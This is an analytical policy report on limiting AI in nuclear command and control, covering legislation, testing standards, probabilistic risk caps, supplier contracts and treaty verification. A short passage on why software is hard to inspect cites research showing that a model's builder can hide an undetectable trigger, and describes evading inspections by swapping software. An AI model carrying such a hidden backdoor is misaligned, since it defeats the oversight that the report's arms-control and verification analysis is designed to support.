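In *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026), Huber described the final bill as still under negotiation on 28 November. The reasons had nothing to do with AI. In *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), Lee reports that the House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's. Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran, and House Republicans also planned to attach a disputed voting law. If the bill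 fails, so will the ban, which hardly anyone opposes, and the new Congress will have to start again in January.

### What other governments have in law

No other nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have a statute limiting AI in decisions on nuclear use. Their rules mostly set out who gives the order. The French defence code makes the chief of the defence staff responsible for carrying out an order from the president. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Putin approved by decree in 2024, reserves the decision for the president. Pakistan has had a National Command Authority Act since 2010. India relies on a cabinet statement from 2003, and the British prime minister acts under prerogative powers that need no statute.

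North Korea's law is the most worrying. Since 2022 it has required a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This may mean that officers hold orders in advance, not that a machine fires the missiles, but outsiders can't tell which. Either way, a binding rule can require automation as well as forbid it.

Civilian AI laws do little to regulate AI in nuclear weapons systems. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company supplies them. The stated reasons are that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for lethal force. The Act would also be hard to enforce in military settings, because it relies on documents and inspections that France, the EU's only nuclear-armed member, would be unlikely to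 allow in its command posts. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence. A model sold to both hospitals and armies still has to meet the EU's civilian rules, so the military may benefit indirectly from some of the testing, but that testing won't cover missile warnings.

### Testing AI before it enters the command system

The Pentagon could set a standard even without a law. Under the framework that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, evaluators would measure how often a model invents information, using data close to what it would process in service. They would also watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, and have teams attack the model and its operators together. These tests suit routes 1 (false warning), 2 and 4 (intrusion) well because they examine the person and the software as a unit.

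Five defence and nuclear offices would write the framework, and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it with Strategic Command. This would give Strategic Command a conflict of interest, because it wants the tools and would help decide whether they pass. Its knowledge of the work is indispensable, but an outside body should be able to refuse approval, just as the reviewers in a fail-safe review should be independent. The proposal would also give AI specialists a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates American nuclear programmes. They could easily join a subcommittee, since that would not require a new law.

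Participants in the 2025 workshop also asked whether AI is needed at all, noting that leaders can gain time to decide in other ways, such as by changing doctrine. A test that compared an AI tool only with the old software would leave out that option.

### A limit of one in ten million

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a more ambitious standard. They argue that a human in the loop doesn't guarantee safety, and that governments should instead cap the probability of an accidental launch at, for example, 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Engineers could then meet the limit with any mix of software, people and procedures. The cap would apply equally to old rule-based software and the newest AI models.

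Nobody could show compliance by running the system and waiting. If accidents happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−λT). To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, T must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000001 ≈ 30 million system-years.

The nine nuclear-armed states have had nuclear weapons for roughly 500 years in total, counting from each country's first weapon, with no known accidental nuclear launch. By the same formula, that record only rules out an accidental launch rate above about 3.0/500, or 1 in 170 a year for each state, which is some 60,000 times the proposed cap. Most of those years also came before machine learning, and a new model would start with no record.

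The case for safety therefore has to rest on the components. Saltini and Pan borrow a method from nuclear power called an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. With invented numbers, suppose that software reports an attack that isn't happening once every ten years. The backup system fails to correct the error 1 time in 100, operators then fail to catch it 1 time in 100, and leaders who receive the false report order a strike 1 time in 100. The risk is

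0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or exactly 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Some of these figures are testable. About 300 trials without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that a safeguard fails less than 1 per cent of the time, and exercises could supply that many.

But the multiplication works only if each figure already accounts for the earlier failures, and safeguards can share a weakness just as warning channels can. If whatever makes the backup fail also misleads the operators half the time, the third factor rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the risk becomes 5 in a million, fifty times the cap. The last factor is even harder to test, because a president in an exercise knows that no missiles are coming. The cap also applies to the sum of all possible faults, and this one fault uses up the whole allowance even with the original figures.

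Reactor regulators have faced the same problem for decades. Saltini and Pan trace the method to a 1975 American study, and by 1986 the US regulator had a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Power reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two very large releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 10,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the American benchmark. Neither plant was under American regulation, so this doesn't show that American calculations are wrong by that factor. But at Fukushima one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators, and multiplying the probabilities of separate failures as if they were independent understates the risk of such a shared failure.

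Aviation regulators expect each type of catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they don't allow any single fault to cause one. For software, they generally require manufacturers to show rigorous development, tracing each requirement to code and tests, rather than estimate a probability of failure. Machine learning is hard to certify this way because nobody writes down the rules that the model learns. A safety case can also fail when it relies on people. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would quickly recognise and correct a faulty flight-control system, but in 2018 and 2019 two crews didn't manage to, and 346 people died.

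The Pentagon already accepts numerical limits for the weapons themselves. Since 1968 it has required that a warhead in normal conditions have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of accidental nuclear detonation over its lifetime. Engineers design for this with switches and components that fail safely. They can largely predict the behaviour of these parts using physics, but a warning model and a frightened officer are much less predictable.

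Saltini and Pan acknowledge most of this. They accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable, but think the attempt is still worthwhile. They are right that governments should try, but a cap could do harm if officials adjusted uncertain inputs until the total fell below it. A better rule would require an event tree before any AI enters the warning or decision chain. It would also require testable safeguards to pass their tests, and keep some requirements, such as independent sensors, whatever the total. Reactor regulators also kept their layers of backup when they began using probabilistic risk estimates.

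### Suppliers as a point of control

Private companies develop most advanced AI, so they could refuse to supply it for certain uses. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish terms that forbid customers to use their models to develop nuclear weapons. These terms are mainly useful against criminals and terrorists, because the government's contract determines what a military may do with a model in a command post. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable held that February, therefore suggests that AI companies set their own red lines against putting their systems in charge of a launch.

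On 9 January 2026, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology company.

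Nuclear launch wasn't one of Anthropic's two red lines, but nuclear weapons still came up in its dispute with the Pentagon. According to a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, they argued over whether the military could use Anthropic's model to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States, and gave conflicting accounts of the chief executive's answer. Using AI to stop a missile is very different from using it to launch one, but the Pentagon had a fair point that a commander shouldn't need a company's permission during an attack. If a supplier could switch off a model in a crisis, the command system would also have a new way to fail.

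The wording of the law matters more when a contract allows "any lawful use". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that federal law doesn't clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's ban, letting AI decide on a launch would become unlawful, and a supplier that had accepted the Pentagon's clause wouldn't have to allow it. Some contracts already tie their limits to the law. OpenAI published a clause from its Pentagon agreement that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the Pentagon loosens its policy, that limit loosens too, unless a statute still requires human control.

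Suppliers have limited power over how militaries use AI. A military that dislikes one company's terms can go to another, or download an open model and run it without the developer's cooperation. On a classified network, the supplier may not see how officers use its product. A refusal by American companies wouldn't bind Chinese or Russian ones.

Companies can help more by giving the military information about their products. Contracts could require them to disclose known faults, give notice before changing a model, report failures that other customers have found, and say whether two warning tools share a model or training data. The military needs to know what the tools share to keep its warning channels independent, and it may have no other way to find out. Suppliers would have to give up some commercial secrecy, but these duties wouldn't give them a veto over operations.

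### Secrecy and presidential power

A common objection is that secrecy prevents effective outside oversight. Saltini (2025) notes in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that most information about nuclear command systems is classified, so outside researchers can form only an approximate picture. Members of Congress can see more, but the 2026 roundtable found that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, while developers don't understand nuclear operations. An official could answer all of a committee's questions truthfully and still leave out a crucial fact.

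Still, oversight has been possible despite secrecy. After the false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and published a report. In 1981 Congress's auditors publicly described what had gone wrong with the warning computers. Neither report gave Moscow a way to defeat the system. A modern equivalent could combine a public summary with a classified annex, the form Slotkin's bill sets out for its waiver notices. Auditors with clearances and technical training could inspect the event trees and the incident records.

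This depends on the executive's cooperation, which may be declining. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* includes a notice that Trump directed federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work and to coordinate with it on those requests. Suppliers might then be slower to tell a committee about known faults. A statutory duty to report would be harder to obstruct than an informal request. Democrats are due to control both chambers from January and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

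Other sceptics doubt that Congress will bind a president on nuclear weapons. The record of the Markey-Lieu bill supports them, and section 1638 shows how a prohibition can be reduced to a mere statement. González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, calls it "misleading" even to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. That is true of military AI in general, most of which the bills would allow or encourage, but it is less fair to the nuclear clauses, which would prohibit one specific use.

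Congress has for years limited presidents' choices on nuclear posture by barring the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the deployed force of intercontinental missiles below 400 or to lower its alert level. A ban on AI launch should be easier to pass than most limits, because it preserves the president's sole authority to order a launch. Bills that would reduce that authority by requiring Congress's approval for a first strike have failed repeatedly. Republicans on the Senate committee accepted the AI clause into their draft, and Slotkin told NOTUS that this showed agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

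The ease of passing a law that requires human control is also a reason to expect little from it, as with the narrower pledges. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, supports such a law but calls it "essential but insufficient". The duties to test, keep records and report failures deserve more of Congress's effort, because they could affect the assessment a president receives.

Because no court could enforce these rules during a fifteen-minute warning of attack, they have to work years earlier, when an officer signs a contract, an engineer designs the link between two systems or an auditor asks for the test results. Those people have time to consult a lawyer, and they can lose their jobs for breaking the law.

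## Treaty limits and how compliance could be checked

A government that wants a binding rule to cover its rival's nuclear systems needs a treaty, and it will usually want a way to check that the rival complies. Congress, for example, can send auditors to the Pentagon but not to a Russian or Chinese command post. No treaty limits AI in nuclear command today. The narrowest proposed limit would ban something no government is known to do, and the broadest would ban some of what militaries are now installing.

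### Three limits, from narrow to broad

The narrowest limit would deny AI the authority to launch a nuclear weapon. Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates automated retaliation as highly risky and advises against it. Such a treaty would turn the national pledges into one legal obligation, but it would have the same weakness. As a commentary in War on the Rocks notes, ruling out a machine takeover does little to prevent unintended launches.

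A second limit would ban AI from starting an attack on another state's NC3, as Sisson and Jiang have proposed for the United States and China. This limit is somewhat broader than the first because it covers software outside a state's own nuclear forces, but it would still permit attacks that a person orders.

A halt on high-risk kinds of AI would reach much further into the command system. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a report for the European Leadership Network, proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states stop putting certain models into the most sensitive parts of NC3. The project behind the report brought together experts from all five countries and had support from the US State Department's arms control bureau.

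Saltini rates both an AI tool's underlying model and its military use. The model rating covers whether people can follow the model's reasoning, how many kinds of task it handles, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how often it gives confident wrong answers or yields to a cyberattack. The use rating depends on where the military puts the tool and how much it does unsupervised. Monitoring equipment health counts as low impact, analysing sensor data as moderate, suggesting courses of action in a crisis as high, and autonomous retaliation as very high. Large language models do badly on the model rating, so the halt would keep them out of the high-impact roles. Specialised models can be dangerous too. Saltini's example is an opaque, error-prone vision model that analyses satellite images.

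The ratings have no numbers yet, so two experts could easily disagree about the same tool. It is also unclear when the halt would end, which a government would want to know before signing. In the report, it lasts until the models are entirely interpretable and their technical risks are gone. That may never happen, so the halt would be close to a permanent ban. The Network's summary of Saltini's proposal describes a pause that lasts until states agree on a framework for assessing the risks, which negotiators might manage in a few years.

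Saltini suggested discussing the halt at two 2024 summits, including the REAIM summit in Seoul. The Seoul text included a sentence on human control but did not include a halt. By 2026 the head of US Strategic Command was calling AI integral to its mission, so negotiators would now also have to decide what happens to tools already in place.

### The Rome Declaration

The broadest proposal is the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration, which Nobel laureates and other experts adopted at a meeting at the Vatican from 14 to 16 July 2026. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command, control and launch nuclear weapons, to keep meaningful human control. It also rules out leaving the final launch decision to an automated system and asks nuclear-armed states for fail-safe reviews. Finally,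 it urges states to lower alert levels, move away from launch on warning, prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons.

The declaration names no individual author. Participants drafted it in groups, and ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* describes a group that dealt with international law, institutions and the prospects for talks among the United States, Russia and China. One of the organising partners was Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that works on nuclear disarmament. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that more than 200 people took part, including religious leaders, AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Nobel laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics.

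Accounts of who signed it differ. ANU reports that the laureates present, including the physicist Brian Schmidt, signed it at Rome's city hall on the last day. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) also lists Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege. Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026) says over a dozen laureates signed, while Angelus News reports more than 200 signatories. The larger figure may include everyone who adopted the text at the assembly. The organisers have since opened it for public signature. None of these accounts names a government among the signatories.

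The word "reckless" in the treaty proposal is hard to apply because the declaration has no test for telling reckless from careful, and every government that puts AI into its command system will think it is being careful. The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't provide a test either. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that how to define it was a recurrent theme at the meeting. A treaty that used these terms could therefore forbid almost everything or almost nothing, depending on what negotiators put in the annexes.

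Nikita Gryazin suggests a more usable minimum in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). Decision-makers should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. He thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time, and that states should start exchanging information and notices in the meantime. His model is the Vienna Document, under which European and other states exchange military information and announce large exercises in advance. He thinks such exchanges in Europe shouldn't require anyone to disclose sensitive nuclear systems, which leaves open how a later treaty could be verified.

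### Detargeting and New START

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that by 30 May their countries would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other. According to the announcement in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, this meant that for the first time in nearly half a century, the two countries would not operate their nuclear forces from day to day as if they were adversaries.

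The promise concerned the target data stored in missile computers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, America's Trident and Peacekeeper missiles hold no target data, while the older Minuteman III holds ocean coordinates because its computer needs a constant reference. Crews can restore real targets in seconds to minutes. Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, writes that the missiles keep their wartime targets in computer memory and calls the pact symbolic. The two accounts may describe different missiles, but neither country's inspectors had any way to check what data the missiles held.

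The Arms Control Association reported in 1997 that critics considered the detargeting promise unverifiable and of no practical military significance. They were right about a deliberate attack. But The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* reasonably credited detargeting with making an accidental nuclear war less likely, even though outside observers couldn't confirm the change. Russian commanders said detargeting didn't harm their readiness at all. Keeping the promise required so little of either side that neither had much reason to break it.

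The New START treaty, which lasted until February 2026, limited things inspectors could count. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. They exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile an identification number, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

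Inspecting a sample works well if a violation stays where it is. Suppose that 5 per cent of a country's missiles carry more warheads than it has declared, and that inspectors check ten missiles a year at random. These figures are invented. The chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent in one year, and 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent in five.

Removing a warhead from a missile is slow and satellites may notice it, whereas software is much easier to swap. If 5 per cent of command computers ran a forbidden program, but the cheating state could restore the permitted version before 99 out of 100 inspections, each inspection of one randomly chosen computer would have a 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 chance of detecting the violation. Fifty inspections over five years would then detect it with a probability of 1 − 0.9995^50, or about 2.5 per cent.

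### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors have sometimes used physical measurements to check compliance with arms treaties. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, recount this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) and see no equivalent instrument for AI.

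Satellites can photograph a missile silo, and perhaps the data centre where a company trained a large model, but they can't see missile-warning software, which may need only one server in a basement. Even if inspectors check the software on site, engineers can install a new version an hour after the inspection.

The same program can also have several uses. An agent that finds weaknesses in a military's own network can find them in a rival's, and a language model that summarises maintenance reports can summarise a missile warning. The boundary of the nuclear system is also hard to define. Nuclear command is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all its forces, so whether a treaty covered an American AI tool could depend on which data the tool received that day.

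The need for secrecy makes compliance even harder to check, because an inspector who learned how a rival's warning software worked would also learn how to fool it. Even complete access might not be enough. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network can't yet provide evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that the builder of a model can hide a trigger in it that no practical amount of outside testing will find.

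### What each check would prove

States could still check some of the things around the AI. Six kinds of check differ considerably in what information they would reveal and how much anyone has tested them.

| Check | What it would reveal to a rival | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of where a state uses AI | Which functions depend on software | General promises, but no full list from any nuclear-armed state |
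| Exchange of test procedures | Which faults a state looks for, and so which it may miss | Proposals |
| Demonstrations of physical separation | The layout of a command site | Rehearsals for warhead inspections, none known for command networks |
| One-way data links | Where data enters and leaves | Routine use in industry, none known under a treaty |
| Mechanical two-person controls | The last steps of a launch | Decades of use, but no inspections by rivals for this purpose |
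| Cryptographic and hardware checks | Very little if they work, a lot if they fail | Demonstrations on civilian computers |

A declaration doesn't prove compliance, but it makes a violation easier to identify. If a state declares that no AI filters its warning data and a defector brings out evidence of a filter, the violation is clear, whereas a state that had made only a vague promise could dispute it. General Assembly resolution 80/23 asks states to provide this kind of information voluntarily. Saltini suggests that the five nuclear-weapon states use their reports to NPT meetings to describe how they manage AI risks, and that states tell one another which uses of AI they fear most.

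Exchanging test procedures would show that a rival knows how to look for faults, but not that it has looked or acted on the results. Saltini also proposes a shared laboratory where countries would attack one another's AI applications to find weaknesses. This would provide stronger evidence, but no military is likely to bring its real warning software, and it might bring a stand-in without the others being able to tell. Even if it brought the real software, a hidden trigger would survive the tests. Such exchanges are more useful for helping a rival avoid accidents than for detecting cheating.

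A host would demonstrate physical separation by letting inspectors trace the cables and confirm that none runs from the warning software to the network that carries launch orders. The inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the empty ports, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does on containers of nuclear material. Britain and Norway have practised a similar visit for warhead dismantlement, with screens and escorts to protect secrets. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain sent the inspectors. The American and Chinese officials who have discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites could try a similar exercise at a disused command post.

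But inspectors can confirm only that the connections they looked for aren't there. They could miss a second cable in another room. Even physically separate systems can be breached without a cable. The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's isolated centrifuge controls in the late 2000s, probably on removable drives.

A one-way data link is easier to examine, because an inspector with a torch and a circuit diagram could check it without reading any code. It is usually an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so data can't travel back. American nuclear power plants use such links to send readings to office networks without letting commands in. In a warning centre, a link could carry sensor data to an AI program, which couldn't then alter the original signal that officers see on a separate screen. But the link can't stop the program from sending a bad summary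 up the chain of command.

Mechanical two-person controls are older still. In an American Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their switches together from positions too far apart for one person to reach both, and normally a second crew in another bunker has to do the same. Software can't take the officers' place if the switches physically complete a circuit, but if they only send a signal to a computer, an inspector has to trust the code. A demonstration would prove that this launch centre needs two people today, but it wouldn't cover submarines at sea or show what persuaded the president to give the order.

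Cryptographic checks would test the software itself. A state would run its approved program, together with a secret random number, through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint. It would give the fingerprint to its rival, who couldn't use it to reconstruct the program. Later, a chip in the command computer would take a fingerprint of whatever was running and sign it. If the two fingerprints matched, the program hadn't changed. Commercial computers already do something similar when they start up. Computer scientists have also produced proofs that a particular neural network gave a particular answer, without revealing the network, but these proofs take a lot of computing time.

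These methods can show that a program has not changed, but not that it is safe or that commanders don't have another computer. They also require a chip that both sides trust, and Russia won't put an American chip in its command post, while the United States won't trust a signature from a Russian one. In 2018 researchers extracted the signing keys from a widely used Intel security feature, which would have let them forge such signatures.

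Either side could tamper with the electronics in detectors that inspectors might use on warheads. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a detector around a 1970s processor, the type used in the Apple II, because it is simple enough to examine and was not designed with warhead inspections in mind. A similar approach could work for nuclear command. Negotiators will probably never be able to verify what a large model does, but they might be able to verify a simple device that sits between the model and the rest of the command system. A treaty could therefore require a one-way link or a two-person switch at a named point, rather than rely on promises that the AI behind it is harmless.

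### "No verification, no treaty"

Sceptics argue that a state shouldn't sign a limit it can't verify. This follows only if a rival could hide a violation, the violation would leave the complying state worse off than having no treaty, and the rival would gain by cheating.

Inspectors mostly can't detect violations in software, but engineers, officers and contractors know what they have installed, and some of them talk. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, shows that insiders can expose a violation but may do so too late. The Soviet Union ran a huge illegal weapons programme for almost two decades, and Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. That was far too late by the usual American standard, which Paul Nitze, a veteran arms control negotiator, described to the Senate in 1988. He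 said that verification is effective if it catches a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it.

The second premise is weaker. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because his government thought the United States didn't need them. The Soviet violation was dangerous, but the treaty hadn't made the United States give up a weapon it would otherwise have kept. An unverifiable treaty can still do harm by making a government complacent or by prompting accusations that an innocent state cannot disprove. A country accused of hiding AI in its launch system, for example, could hardly open that system to foreign inspection.

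The third premise depends on the limit. Let G be the advantage that a state expects from a secret violation, C the extra danger to itself, L its loss if others find out, and p the chance that they do. Cheating pays only if G − C is greater than p × L, so checks deter it when

p > (G − C) / L.

With invented values of 10 for G, 4 for C and 30 for L, the chance of detection has to exceed 20 per cent to deter cheating. The missile inspections in the earlier example, at 92 per cent over five years, would easily do so, but the software inspections, at 2.5 per cent, wouldn't. If C is at least as large as G, as was roughly the case with detargeting, the state has no reason to cheat even when p is zero.

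| Proposed limit | What a secret violation would gain | Who would bear the danger | Checking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI authority to launch | Retaliation even if the leaders are dead | Both sides | Little |
| No AI-initiated attack on NC3 | Speed at the start of a war | Mainly the rival, unless it retaliates | A moderate amount |
| Halt on high-risk AI in warning and advice | Possibly faster assessments | Both sides | Some |
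| Halt on high-risk AI that identifies targets | A better chance of destroying the rival's forces | Mainly the rival | A great deal |
| Rome Declaration's treaty | Depends on the meaning of "reckless" | Depends on the same | Unknown until states define it |

A ban on AI launch authority comes closest to enforcing itself, if AI Frontiers is right that governments don't want to delegate a launch anyway. A state might want automatic retaliation to make its threats more credible, but it would then have to tell its rivals about the system, which would make the violation public. However, the Soviet Union kept its own retaliation system, Perimeter, secret. A leadership that mainly wants to reassure itself has a reason to hide such a system, so a little checking is still needed. Declarations and a few demonstrations of two-person controls would probably be enough.

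A ban on AI-initiated cyberattacks against NC3 is harder to verify than a ban on all cyber operations against it, which the Rome Declaration calls for. A state that finds an intruder in its warning network knows that someone broke in and may be able to work out who, but it can't tell from the traces whether a person or a program made the decision. The attacker could always claim that an officer had approved the attack, which would be a defence only under the narrower ban. Military planners will resist the broader ban, but they would have a better chance of knowing when a rival had broken it.

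The halt has to be split because its parts create different incentives. Keeping error-prone language models out of the warning chain, like adding a second warning channel, protects the state that does it, whatever its rival does. This part would address routes 1 (false warning) and 2 (hurried reliance on machines). But governments may not see their own interest clearly. A military that fears falling behind may underestimate C, and a rival's unverified promise won't do much to reassure it. One-way links and declarations would help by giving its planners more to rely on than a promise.

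The sceptics are right about software that finds missile launchers or submarines. It mainly endangers the rival of the country using it, a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage, and the same software has conventional military uses. None of the six checks would reveal whether an analyst had used it to look for nuclear forces. A government worried about such software would do better to seek limits on things inspectors can count, such as missiles, or to make its own forces harder to find.

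## How geopolitics and the state of arms control change the choice

New START, the last treaty capping the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Since then, no treaty has let the United States and Russia count each other's missiles, which is far easier than checking software. Some measures, such as hotlines and launch notices, can survive in these conditions, but a limit that needs inspectors probably can't. The choice of measure therefore depends on which governments have to agree and the state of their relations.

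### What survived New START

New START had been breaking down for years. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, his conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks involve Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States responded in kind. Even so, the State Department found no large-scale Russian breach of the treaty's limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during parts of 2024.

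In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, until February 2027. Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Both countries have spare warheads and could mount many of them within months or a few years. The Federation of American Scientists thinks deployed forces could nearly double if each side loaded everything it could, though it considers that highly unlikely.

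New START also protected satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking compliance, and CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* points out that this made both more confident that nobody was attacking their early-warning systems. Now that this promise is gone, an analyst whose warning satellite stops working has one less reason to assume a malfunction rather than an attack.

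The older risk-reduction agreements still work. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told RIA Novosti in March 2026 that the 1988 agreement on launch notification was operating. The 1971 agreement on reporting interference with warning systems has no end date. The risk reduction centres remain open around the clock, and *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) counts 13 treaties and agreements that the American centre served. The American and Russian armed forces kept an emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine, and the United States announced on the day New START expired that regular high-level military contacts would resume, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*.

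Talks about limits look unlikely. In October 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Ryabkov said that Russia and the United States had no bilateral dialogue on strategic stability, only occasional meetings on the sidelines of international events. The day after the Shenzhen declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, Kommersant, another Russian newspaper, quoted him as seeing no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, with or without China. The wider treaty system is also struggling. In May the NPT review conference ended without a final document for the third time in a row.

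SIPRI (2026) gives these estimates of the nine arsenals in January 2026:

| Country | Military stockpile | Of which deployed | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | None or very few | 170 |
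| Israel | 90 | None or very few | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | None or very few | 60 |

The American and Russian figures for deployed warheads exceed 1,550 partly because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

China's main argument against limits is that its nuclear stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one and a seventh the size of the Russian one. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador said that the country wouldn't join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump told Fox News in November that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. After such a cut, the United States would still have 1,700 warheads in its stockpile, almost three times as many as China.

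China may be softening its position slightly. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's statement before the Shenzhen summit left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, but one omission is weak evidence of a new policy. China's argument that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs is also less convincing than it was. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country.

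### What makes an agreement more or less feasible

War badly damages negotiations on arms limits but does much less harm to emergency channels. Moscow and Washington stopped discussing limits because of the war in Ukraine, but their officers kept a line open. During the Cold War, they mostly kept nuclear talks separate from their other disputes. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, now rejects that separation and has asked for "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia as a whole. China has similarly linked nuclear talks to its dispute with Washington over Taiwan.

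Limits on AI will probably have to rely on trust for longer than limits on missiles, because compliance is harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists considers on-site inspections politically implausible for now and suggests that states instead help each other count missile launchers and bombers from space. That might save a limit on missiles, but it wouldn't help with warning software, which satellites can't detect.

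Equal ceilings on warheads suit countries with roughly equal forces. Between the United States and China, an equal ceiling would either permit a large Chinese build-up or require large American cuts. A rule that a person must approve a warning avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many weapons each country has. But a government with few weapons may feel it needs faster software to save those weapons from a first strike.

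Existing channels make a new agreement easier, since adding a form to a working office is simpler than creating the office. Domestic politics can make it harder. An American treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so it needs votes from both parties. A president can make a political commitment alone, but the next president can drop it. Xi and Putin don't face that obstacle, but they can suspend an agreement as quickly as they can approve it.

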